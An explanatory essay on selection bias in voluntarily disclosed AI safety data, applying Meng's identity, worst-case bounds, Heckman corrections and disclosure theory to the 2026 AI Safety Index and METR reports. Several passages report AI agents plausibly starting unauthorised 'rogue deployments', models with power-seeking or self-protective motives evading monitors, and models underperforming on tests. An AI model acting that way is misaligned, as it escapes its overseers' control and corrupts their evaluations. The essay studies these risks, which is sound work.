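# Selection bias when AI companies volunteer their own safety data

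## What safety data do AI companies volunteer, and where can selection enter?

Much of what outsiders know about the safety of advanced AI systems comes from the companies that build them. Researchers and public-interest groups ask these companies for test results, access to models or answers to questionnaires, and the companies decide what to share. This is voluntary disclosure, meaning that no law requires the companies to share the information. When researchers use it to draw conclusions about the whole field, those conclusions may be wrong, because the companies that chose to contribute may differ from those that did not.

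The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it e-mailed nine of them a 35-question survey on April 20, 2026, about matters they seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. In July the institute published grades for all nine and called "existential safety", meaning readiness for extreme risks from future AI, the weakest area "industry-wide". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated the finding, calling the category weakest "across the industry" just after naming the four companies that had not replied.

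The claim may well be right. The seven reviewers who set the grades relied mainly on public documents, which they had for all nine companies, and used the survey only to fill gaps. For four companies, those gaps remained. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency.

The target group is all the companies that researchers want a finding to describe, whether or not they took part. Participants are companies that supply what a study asked of them. A non-participant may have refused, ignored the request or withdrawn. An aggregate finding is a statement about several companies together, such as an average, a total, a worst case, or "at least one company has this problem". Selection bias is the gap between a finding from participants and the truth about the target group, when that gap arises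 because participation is correlated with what the researchers measure.

Missing data can make the industry look safer or less safe than it is. A study that leaves out non-participants will overstate safety if the missing companies are the worse ones. An index that grades every company can understate safety if reviewers who see no evidence of a safeguard grade the company as if it had none.

### Missing by chance and missing because of content

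Suppose six companies had 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 serious incidents with their AI agents last year, an average of 5. A researcher asks all six for their counts, and three reply. If chance decides which three (say a spam filter blocks the other e-mails), the researcher's average may still be too high or too low, but 18 of the 20 possible groups of three average between 3.3 and 6.7, and the errors cancel out across all 20.

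Suppose instead that every company with more than five incidents prefers not to answer. The researcher receives 1, 2 and 3 and reports an average of 2. Repeating the survey under the same conditions would give the same error, and so would surveying sixty companies with the same spread of incidents and the same reluctance. In the spam-filter case, by contrast, a larger survey would bring the average closer to the truth. The researcher cannot tell from the replies alone which case applies, because chance could also produce 1, 2 and 3.

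### What the companies hold

Unreleased models are probably the hardest to study from outside. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and outsiders cannot test a model until it is offered to them. Even released models are hard to assess through the public product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a commercial service can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave an evaluator with too few runs for a reliable result. Companies also decide who sees raw reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer. These traces help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refused or underperformed.

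*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal evaluation results as records that only the companies can access. Outsiders get summaries of some of these records, such as those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, neither the government nor independent researchers can validate the results. Information about how a company monitors its own AI agents for harmful behavior is also internal. Some facts, such as a company's financial ties to the organizations that test its models, come to light only when somebody sends a questionnaire.

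Three projects have gathered safety-related data from several AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, is an external evaluator, meaning an outside organization that tests a company's models or reviews its safety evidence. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with incidents that companies had reported to it privately. The AI Safety Index combines survey answers with public documents. The third project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is named for the large general-purpose models on which AI products run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, which measures openness and only indirectly safety. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports for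 them. For the other six companies it scored, the researchers compiled the reports from public information.

### Five points at which selection enters

Information about an event inside a company can drop out at five points before anyone makes a claim about the industry. The company might not take part, it might not cover the relevant model or question, nobody might measure the result, the company might redact or withdraw it, or the evaluator might leave it out.

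Evaluators first choose which companies to include. The Future of Life Institute picked its nine companies by their place on a capability leaderboard and their continued investment, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Wan and colleagues left out nonprofit and academic developers, and companies that had released no model in 2025. Other evaluators could reasonably choose a different target group. The chosen companies then decide whether to take part, and their decision matters most when the evaluator depends on their cooperation throughout. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) contains a plan to partner with AI companies, assess each one, and combine the assessments into public "industry-wide" ones. Even a large company adds no inside information to the combined assessments if it declines to partner.

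Even companies that take part give outsiders limited access. Those that wrote reports for the transparency index each selected a flagship model as of May 2025, in consultation with the researchers and by set criteria (resources spent, capability, impact on society). OpenAI's entry therefore covers o3, and Google's covers Gemini 2.5. Focusing on one model is sensible for comparison, but readers learn little about a company's other models or what its own staff were using that month. Survey rules also limit what companies disclose. For the previous edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) told companies not to share confidential information because it planned to publish all responses in full. This lets readers check the answers, but it excludes anything a company is unwilling to make public. Time limits coverage too. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators, Apollo Research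 and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Selection can also happen before there is anything to disclose, because even a candid company cannot report the result of a test it never ran. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies rarely evaluate a model both with and without its safety measures, although either result alone can mislead. A test can also be too weak to show what a model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies do too little to draw out their models' capabilities, and share too little for outsiders to judge how far this understates the danger. The choice of research topics has a similar effect.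 Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, and found that only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes issues in real-world use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial settings. The academic share was 6%, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation.

Companies may still withhold safety material that exists. One way is redaction, the removal of non-public information from a report before publication, at the company's request. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines bills in four American states that would require companies to publish their safety protocols but let them redact trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test that a rival could copy from its basic premise alone. The developer could redact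 the whole procedure and still comply. As of September 2025, the bills gave the state no way to contest a redaction. The same problem arises in voluntary work whenever the company has the final say over what is published. Strauss and colleagues, for example, describe academic partnerships in which researchers need corporate approval to publish.

A company's withdrawal from a study is harder to notice than a redaction. A blacked-out paragraph, or a note that the company removed one, shows readers where something is missing. In a silent exit, a company leaves a study and nobody tells readers that it ever took part, so they have no sign that anything is missing.

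Lastly, evaluators do not share everything they know. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Staff may discuss specific published points, but outside official communication they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no company has anything close to a given capability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, since a listener could work out the rest by elimination. Companies would be unlikely to show METR their unreleased models without rules like these. Still, the people best placed to compare companies, or to say which one turned them down, cannot do so informally, so the public depends on what goes into the official report.

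Governments hold back results too. The Decoder reported that the US standards agency NIST never published the results of an exercise in which teams attacked several companies' AI systems, reportedly for political reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes a White House evaluation scheme, which it describes as invite-only, for not publishing its results. Withholding results biases the public picture only if evaluators withhold some kinds of results more often than others. A rule that covers all results, like METR's, may therefore cause less bias than case-by-case discretion.

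### Why companies withhold

Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information, so a missing answer is weak evidence that the answer is bad. The broadest reason is trade secrecy. Hattingh explains that under American law, almost any information, including knowledge of what does not work, can qualify as a trade secret if the firm keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, xAI has argued against a California law on training data that took effect in January 2026 on the grounds that compliance would force it to reveal trade secrets.

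Companies also have security and misuse reasons to limit access. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, so owners have a strong motive to guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to infer its size and architecture, and that one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model without refusals to prepare a cyberattack. They think technical safeguards and practices from other industries could probably contain these risks, so security is a better argument for controlling access than for denying it.

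One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report, which is believable because the form had 100 items and participants had four weeks to complete it, or up to six on request. Another said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency does not suit a company that sells mainly to businesses.

The industry itself cites legal exposure as a reason for withholding safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about serious AI risks with one another. The forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

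A company's reason for withholding safety data can be sincere and still produce selection bias. A company with many incidents faces more legal risk than one with few, so sincere legal caution removes the worst records first. Lack of time may have the same effect if companies with small safety teams are both too busy to answer and less careful. Careful and careless companies alike want to protect their model weights, so refusals for that reason should bias the data less.

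There is also some evidence that concern for appearances affects what companies publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, relays the account of a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. It also cites a *Financial Times* article in which former Google DeepMind researchers described growing caution about papers that might help competitors or make the company's Gemini models look worse than rival ones. These are a few recollections, some second-hand, and other staff quoted in the post say they publish freely. The post acknowledges that its discussion of motives is speculative, and guesses that ordinary causes, such as the effort of writing up results, explain why most unpublished safety research stays internal.

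## How far can findings from volunteers differ from the truth about the industry?

The error in a study's average depends on how many companies stay out and how much they differ from those that take part. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) and applied it to polling for the 2016 US presidential election. The formula works equally well for a group of nine AI companies.

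### Meng's identity

Take a target group of companies, each with a score. Let f be the share of companies that take part, and let σ be the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Let ρ be the correlation, across the whole target group, between a company's score and its participation, counting participation as 1 and non-participation as 0. If high scorers are likelier to take part, ρ is positive. If low scorers are likelier to take part, it is negative. Then:

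participants' average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

To derive the formula, we first calculate the participants' average by multiplying each company's score by its 1 or 0, averaging the products over the whole target group, and dividing by f. Subtracting the true average leaves a fraction with f as the denominator. The numerator is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance between participation and score. This covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, which are σ for the scores and √(f(1 − f)) for a list of ones and zeros with a share f of ones. Dividing by f gives the formula.

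Equivalently, the error equals the share of companies that stayed out multiplied by the gap between the participants' average and the non-participants' average.

This is all algebra, so it holds whatever the companies' reasons for staying out, as long as the scores are correct for the companies that took part. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. False answers would add an error that the formula does not account for.

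The middle term, √((1 − f) / f), is 3 when a tenth of the group takes part, 1 when half does, and one third when nine tenths do. Even a tiny correlation can therefore cause a large error when participation is low. Meng estimated from a large 2016 election survey that the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and answering the survey was about −0.005, meaning Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to answer than other people. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, answered such a survey, and about half of all voters supported Trump, the error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The survey would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

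A correlation of 0.005 is more than 70 times what chance would typically produce among 231 million eligible voters. When chance alone decides who takes part, the typical size of ρ is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the size of the target group, which gives about 0.00007 for those voters. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes in a review of current methods that other kinds of sample don't guarantee this.

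### The formula applied to nine AI companies

The July 2026 AI Safety Index scored companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, as with American school grades. The five companies that answered its survey scored 2.66 (Anthropic), 2.28 (OpenAI), 2.01 (Google DeepMind), 1.32 (Meta) and 0.88 (Z.ai). The four that did not answer scored 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud), 0.65 (xAI), 0.47 (DeepSeek) and 0.33 (Mistral).

The respondents average 1.83 and all nine companies average 1.27, so a researcher who had only the respondents' scores would overestimate the overall average by 0.56, roughly the difference between a C− and a D+. In the formula, f is 5/9, the middle term is 0.89 and σ is 0.80, so ρ is about 0.78. The simpler version gives the same result by multiplying the share of companies that are missing, four ninths, by the difference between the two groups' averages, 1.25.

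The five companies that answered have the five highest scores, so no other set of five could have produced a larger overestimate. If the five had been picked at random, the typical error would have been about 0.25. Higher participation would have reduced the error, even if the highest-scoring companies always answered first. The error would have been 1.04 if only the top three had answered, 0.25 with the top seven, and 0.12 with every company except Mistral.

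This is only an illustration, because the grades measure disclosed practice and not safety itself. Some of the correlation also arises because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators that reviewers grade. This direct effect is probably small. Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in one of six categories, so with equal weights it could change a company's overall score by at most 0.07. The answers may have a larger indirect effect by giving reviewers evidence of good practice they would not otherwise have seen.

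The non-participants' scores are available here because the institute graded every company. Usually they are missing, and nobody can calculate ρ. As Meng explains, data that cover only participants contain no direct information about how they differ from other companies. At best, a researcher can take a plausible range for ρ from similar studies and see how much the result changes. For example, if σ is 0.80, correcting for a ρ of 0.4 would lower the estimate from the respondents' average of 1.83 to about 1.54.

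### Bounds when the missing scores are unknown

Another approach is to calculate the lowest and highest averages possible, given every value the missing companies could have. These are called the worst-case bounds. The economist Charles Manski, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), describes how economists have developed this approach since 1989.

Suppose the four non-participants' scores were unknown. The five known scores add up to 9.15, so the average for all nine companies would be 1.02 if the missing four all scored 0, and 2.93 if they all scored 4.3. The difference between these bounds, 1.91, is the share of companies missing (4/9) times the length of the scale (4.3). Hearing from more companies narrows the bounds only if it reduces the missing share.

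Bounds this wide are not very informative, and for that reason some statisticians have given up on them. William Cochran helped to propose a similar method for surveys in 1954 but, as Manski recounts, later judged the results too large to be useful. Manski's answer is that wide bounds are an honest account of what the data show. Stronger assumptions narrow them, but at a price that he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusion. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. For the index, that looks like this:

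| Assumption about the four missing companies | Average for all nine |
|---|---|
| None | 1.02 to 2.93 |
| None of them beats the best participant | 1.02 to 2.20 |
| On average, they do no better than the participants | 1.02 to 1.83 |
| None of them beats the worst participant | 1.02 to 1.41 |
| On average, they do exactly as well as the participants | 1.83 |

The true figure is 1.27, and only the last assumption excludes it. Researchers make this assumption, often without mentioning it, when they treat the participants' average as the industry's. Survey researchers usually call it "missing at random", meaning that whether a score is missing is unrelated to the score itself. Manski considers this rarely believable unless the researcher used a lottery to decide who would be observed.

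The assumption that no non-participant beats the worst participant gives the most useful bounds, but it is fragile. It barely holds for the overall scores, where the lowest-scoring participant, Z.ai, got 0.88 and the highest-scoring non-participant, Alibaba Cloud, got 0.87. It fails in four of the index's six categories. Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms and better than Z.ai on governance, while xAI did better than Z.ai on risk assessment and safety frameworks. The weaker assumption, that non-participants do no better than participants on average, is easier to defend. It implies that the industry's average is no higher than the participants' average.

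### Why statistical corrections and tests help little

Economists have a well-known two-step method for correcting selection bias, which James Heckman published in 1979. The researcher first uses traits known for every company, such as size or country, to estimate how likely each one was to take part. The researcher then calculates a correction term from these estimates and adds it to the equation that predicts the participants' scores. The term stands for hidden factors that affect both participation and the score. For instance, a company with a careless culture might both ignore surveys and have poor safeguards.

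The Heckman correction works best with a variable that affects participation but not the score. For example, the survey e-mail might have gone to an outdated address at some companies by accident. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared several methods on simulated data in which hidden factors drove selection. The Heckman correction removed nearly all the bias when it had such a variable, but every method stayed biased without one. Weighting the data by the true probability of participation, which no real researcher would know, did not solve the problem either.

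It is hard to think of a variable that affects whether an AI company volunteers data but not its safety score. Company size, for example, affects both whether there is staff to fill in a questionnaire and how much safety work the company can do. Without a suitable variable, the researcher has to calculate the correction term from the same traits that predict the score. The correction term and those traits then overlap so much that the data can barely separate their effects, and the result depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

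Even when those assumptions are true, small samples can make the correction unreliable. Stolzenberg and Relles (1990), in *Theory Testing in a World of Constrained Research Design*, ran 14,400 analyses of simulated data with few observations and many missing cases, and found that Heckman's method frequently made estimates worse. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed the research and concluded that when the overlap problem is serious, estimates from the participants alone are more robust than the corrected ones. Those estimates are still biased, but they vary less.

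Newer methods relax some of the requirements. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) shows how a researcher could do without the special variable. But its proof concerns what one could learn from unlimited data, and here a researcher would have to estimate the first step from nine companies' yes-or-no answers. *Is the Magic Still There*, a study of the method's use in criminal sentencing research, calls the real problem with selection bias "substantive, not technical", since any correction requires understanding where the bias comes from and how large it is. With so few AI companies, a researcher would probably learn more by asking each one that declined why it did so than by running a regression.

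Significance tests do not solve the problem either, because the usual margin of error accounts only for chance. For the five respondents, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 2.73, which contains the true average of 1.27 only because the sample is so small. Meng describes a "Big Data Paradox: the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With a hundred times as many companies and the same pattern of scores and refusals, the interval would shrink to about 1.77 to 1.89 and no longer contain the true average.

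A researcher could instead test whether participants differ from non-participants, but this requires scores for the non-participants, which are usually missing. With few companies, even extreme selection can also look like chance. There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, so if the five best took part, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 126, which is fairly strong evidence of selection. But if the four best of six companies took part, the probability would be 1 in 15, or 6.7%. That fails the usual 5% threshold, although selection could not have been any stronger. A non-significant result in so small a group is therefore of little use in judging whether selection bias is present.

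Researchers can also use the Heckman method to test for selection bias. Yamagata's *On Testing Sample Selection Bias under the Multicollinearity Problem* found that two standard tests have very little power to detect bias when the traits overlap heavily. A third, the likelihood ratio test, stayed powerful, but it needs a full statistical model of who takes part and why.

### The error depends on the kind of finding

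So far the aggregate finding has been a simple average, but many findings about AI safety are not. The earlier example shows how much this matters. The six companies had 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 serious incidents, and only the first three replied.

| Aggregate finding | Based on the three replies | True for all six | What follows without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents | 2 | 5 | At least 1 |
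| Total number of incidents | 6 | 30 | At least 6 |
| Most incidents at one company | 3 | 9 | At least 3 |
| At least one company had an incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every company had fewer than five | Yes | No | Nothing |

A total of counts cannot fall as more companies reply, so the participants' total is always a minimum for the whole industry. Doubling it from 6 to 12 because half of the companies replied would repeat the mistake of assuming that the missing companies resemble the others, and here it gives less than half the true number.

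A single missing company can completely change the worst case. The lowest score among the index's respondents was 0.88, and the lowest overall was 0.33. Even if eight of the nine companies had answered, the lowest overall score could have been anything from 0 up to the lowest of those eight. For some dangers, the worst case matters more than the average. If one company's AI escapes human control, the other companies' good average will not help much. Meng's formula does not cover worst cases, and in 2018 Meng called extending the approach to maximums and minimums an open problem.

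An existence claim, such as "at least one company has this problem", is the most robust kind of claim, because one confirmed case proves it no matter which other companies declined to take part. However, it does not show how common the problem is.

An average can also be weighted by market share, so that it describes the typical user's experience rather than the typical company's practice. How far it could be off then depends on the missing companies' market share, not their number. Suppose that only OpenAI had answered, with its score of 2.28. The simple average for the nine companies could be anywhere from 0.25 to 4.08. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions at six chatbots in September 2026. Weighted by those sessions, the average for the six would be between about 1.85 and 2.66.

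Market share depends on how it is measured. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported a much lower figure in June. With a share of 50%, the bounds widen to 1.14 and 3.29. Chatbot sessions also leave out models that people run on their own computers and models that companies use internally. The risks from internal models may be as great at a company with few customers as at one with a billion.

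### Why bad news generalizes better than good news

Suppose that five of nine companies take part in a study, and three of the five let AI agents work without monitoring. With no further assumptions, between three and seven of the nine companies do this. If selection is favorable, meaning that the practice is at least as common among non-participants, then at least three of the other four companies must do it too, so the total is six or seven.

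If none of the five participants has the problem, between zero and four companies have it in total. Favorable selection does not narrow this range, because it only requires the problem to be at least as common among the others as among the participants, where the rate is zero. So when the better companies volunteer, a problem found among them probably exists at other companies too, but the absence of a problem among them is weak evidence about the rest.

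METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains both a warning and a reassurance. METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them. If the four volunteers are more careful than other developers, the warning should apply to those developers too, but the reassurance may not.

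It is less clear how widely the warning applies, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and readers do not learn how many of the four had the problem, or how badly. Strictly, the warning shows only that at least one of them had it. METR also let companies withdraw silently and redact their information, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to its assessment. These concessions make the report more likely to omit bad news than to exaggerate it, so they weaken the reassurance more than the warning.

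The asymmetry holds only if participants really do better on the matter in question. If troubled companies were keener to join, perhaps because they wanted outside help, only good news would carry over to the rest of the industry. The problem must also have a cause that the companies share. A flaw in a training method that everybody uses probably affects non-participants too, but a bug in one company's monitoring software is not evidence about the others. Finally, an evaluator who reads a participant's internal records will find failures that nobody could see at a company known only from its public documents. The failures are real, but finding them can make open companies look worse than closed ones.

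### When participants are both safer and more capable

Companies that take part in safety studies may differ from those that don't in how capable their models are, as well as in how careful they are. DeepSeek, for example, did not answer the index survey and had no model among the top ten at the time. The Future of Life Institute kept it in the index anyway, and DeepSeek released a new model soon after the cut-off date. If participating companies also tend to have the strongest models, they may do better than other companies on some risks and worse on others.

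*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how capability and other factors combine. The researchers tested 13 models from eight companies, some of which had answered the index survey and some of which had not. They didn't need the companies' cooperation because the models were publicly available. They scored each model on three factors: misaligned motives, such as seeking power or protecting itself; the capability to cause harm; and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that loss of control requires all three factors at once.

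Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases to test whether the combined score predicts failures. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and another model, acting as monitor, did not detect it. The correlation between the combined score and the failure rate was 0.84 across the 13 models and 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios. Some scenarios explicitly steered the model toward harm, so the failure rates do not measure how often it would fail in ordinary use.

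Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro failed more often despite similar capability, largely because the two models differed in how well they evaded monitoring. Their makers, OpenAI and Google, both answered the index survey, so even companies that take part can differ considerably. In Alibaba's Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning raised capability and also strengthened misaligned motives.

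When risk is the product of several factors, a careful company can have the more dangerous model. Suppose a participant's model scores 0.2 on motive, 0.9 on capability and 0.6 on evasion, for a risk of 0.11. A non-participant's model has worse motives, at 0.5, but scores only 0.4 on both capability and evasion, for a lower risk of 0.08. If the non-participant's capability later rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, its risk rises to 0.18, above the participant's.

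This means that ρ can vary from question to question, even for the same group of participants. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's formula to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. Across the states, the average correlation was clearly positive for support for Donald Trump and close to zero for support for Kamala Harris, so the same respondents who gave a distorted picture of Trump's support gave a fairly accurate one of Harris's. Similarly, a group of AI companies could look better than the industry on whistleblower protection and worse on the risk that a model helps with advanced cyberattacks.

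Whether a finding extends to non-participants depends on the reason for it. A warning that depends on weak oversight probably applies to less careful companies, but one that depends on very high capability may not apply to companies with less capable models, at least until they catch up. The reverse is true of reassuring findings. If the strongest models cannot yet do something dangerous, weaker ones probably cannot either, even at a careless company. But if the participants are safe only because they monitor their agents well, that is not evidence that a company without good monitoring is safe.

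METR's reassurance reflects both how capable the agents are and how good the company's security is, since whether a rogue deployment survives depends on both. It would be harder for a less capable model to keep one going at Anthropic or Google, but it might manage to at a company with weaker security. Without information about that company's models and defenses, an outsider cannot tell whether the lower capability or the weaker security matters more.

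## If silence looks bad, why do companies with poor results stay silent?

If readers take silence as a bad sign, a company with mediocre results has a reason to publish them, because readers will otherwise mistake it for one of the worst. Around 1980, economists showed that this reasoning, carried to its end, leads every company but the worst to disclose, a result they call unraveling. In their research survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin trace the term to Viscusi's *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (1978), which uses labor-market examples to show how certification "unravels from the top down".

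### The unraveling argument

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is 1/2. Each company knows its own score and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. It can publish the exact score or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

At first nobody discloses, and readers value a silent company at 1/2. Every company scoring above 1/2 then publishes its score to improve its standing. The companies still silent score between 0 and 1/2, so readers lower their estimate to the average of 1/4, which gives every company between 1/4 and 1/2 a reason to publish. The estimate falls to 1/8, then 1/16, and after ten rounds only companies scoring below about 0.001 are still silent. The process ends at 0, where the worst possible company neither gains nor loses by disclosing.

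Companies can skip these rounds by working out the end point in advance. Suppose readers assume that a silent company scores s. Companies above s disclose, so the silent ones lie between 0 and s and, if scores are evenly spread, average s/2. The readers' estimate is correct only if s = s/2, which means s = 0. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves the same result for scores that aren't evenly spread by observing that the average of a varied group is always below its best member, so the best silent company always wants to disclose.

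Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller leaves the label blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". For the same reason, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again, so the argument doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

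Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal product data but cannot misreport it. He also pointed out that the conclusion depends on a demanding assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

If unraveling worked in AI, selection bias would hardly matter. Nearly every company would take part in safety studies, and the participants' average would be close to the true one. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute surveyed in 2026, at least eight should have answered. Only five did, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong:

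- Disclosure is free, and readers can verify what a company discloses.
- Readers know that the company has the information.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good.
- Readers draw the correct conclusion from silence.

Dranove and Jin's longer list includes the assumption that the public already knows how quality varies across the industry. They give cigarettes as a case where this assumption fails. All manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt demand for all of them. An AI company with the best record might likewise keep quiet about a risk that the public has not yet noticed. If every company is silent about a risk, readers cannot conclude that any one of them does worse than the others, but the risk may be greater than the public thinks.

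Without verification, a company with a score of 0.1 could claim 0.9. Readers would then ignore all claims, and a company that really had 0.9 would gain nothing by saying so. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anybody can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Many survey answers about AI safety lie somewhere between the two. Readers can easily check whether a company has published a whistleblower policy, but it is harder to check whether its staff can raise concerns freely.

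Grossman proposes warranties as a substitute for disclosure when buyers can't verify quality but can see a product fail. Buyers suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI company could similarly accept liability for harm its agents cause. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product's quality, whereas harm from an AI agent also depends on how customers use it.

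### When disclosure costs something

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. This cost can represent the work of preparing and verifying information, or the damage done when competitors see it. A company with score x that discloses ends up with x − c, where c is the cost measured on the same scale as the scores.

Let T be the threshold, the score at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent companies lie between 0 and T, so readers value them at T/2. A company at the threshold gets T − c from disclosing and T/2 from staying silent, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent. The chain of inferences starts as before, but the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, then slowly approaches 0.2 without falling below it. A company with a score of 0.15 knows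 that readers value its silence at only 0.1, but disclosure would leave it with 0.05.

The companies that disclose have scores between 2c and 1, so they average 1/2 + c, which is higher than the average for all companies by exactly c, the cost of disclosure. If the cost is 0.1, the companies that disclose average 0.6 and the silent ones average 0.1. If the cost is above 1/4, even some companies with above-average scores stay silent. At 1/2 or more, no company discloses, so silence reveals nothing about a company's score.

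The decision depends on the cost of answering relative to what a company gains from a good reputation for safety. Suppose answering a questionnaire takes $50,000 worth of staff and legal time. If being thought the safest company rather than the least safe is worth $1 million, then c is 0.05 and only the bottom tenth stay silent. If it is worth $100,000, c is 0.5 and no company answers. A company may therefore refuse to fill in a cheap form because its customers and investors care little about safety, even if its answers would not be terrible.

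Weak tests also lead more companies to stay silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports that later work by Verrecchia showed that the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. In the example, suppose a test is so noisy that readers value a company at 0.75 after the best result and 0.25 after the worst. This halves the range, and with the cost still at 0.1, the share of silent companies doubles from 20% to 40%. The weak tests that critics find in AI companies' evaluation reports therefore give a company with good results less reason to publish them.

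Disclosure may also become less harmful to a company over time. Verrecchia (1983) suggests this could help explain why firms delay some accounting reports. As information becomes less useful to competitors, firms become willing to disclose worse results. A safety result about an AI model that rivals have already overtaken is less harmful to publish than one about a model still in development. This would make older models look worse than current ones in the published record, even if the only difference were which results were available.

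#### Costs that differ between companies

If every company faces the same disclosure cost, every silent company has a lower score than every company that discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) studies the more realistic case in which costs vary and only the company knows its own. Suppose that half of the companies have no cost and half have a cost of 0.2, so that the average is still 0.1. Readers then value a silent company at about 0.14. Companies with no cost disclose scores above 0.14, and those with the high cost disclose only scores above 0.34. A company with a score of 0.3 may therefore stay silent while one with a score of 0.2 discloses. The share of silent companies also rises from 20% to 24%.

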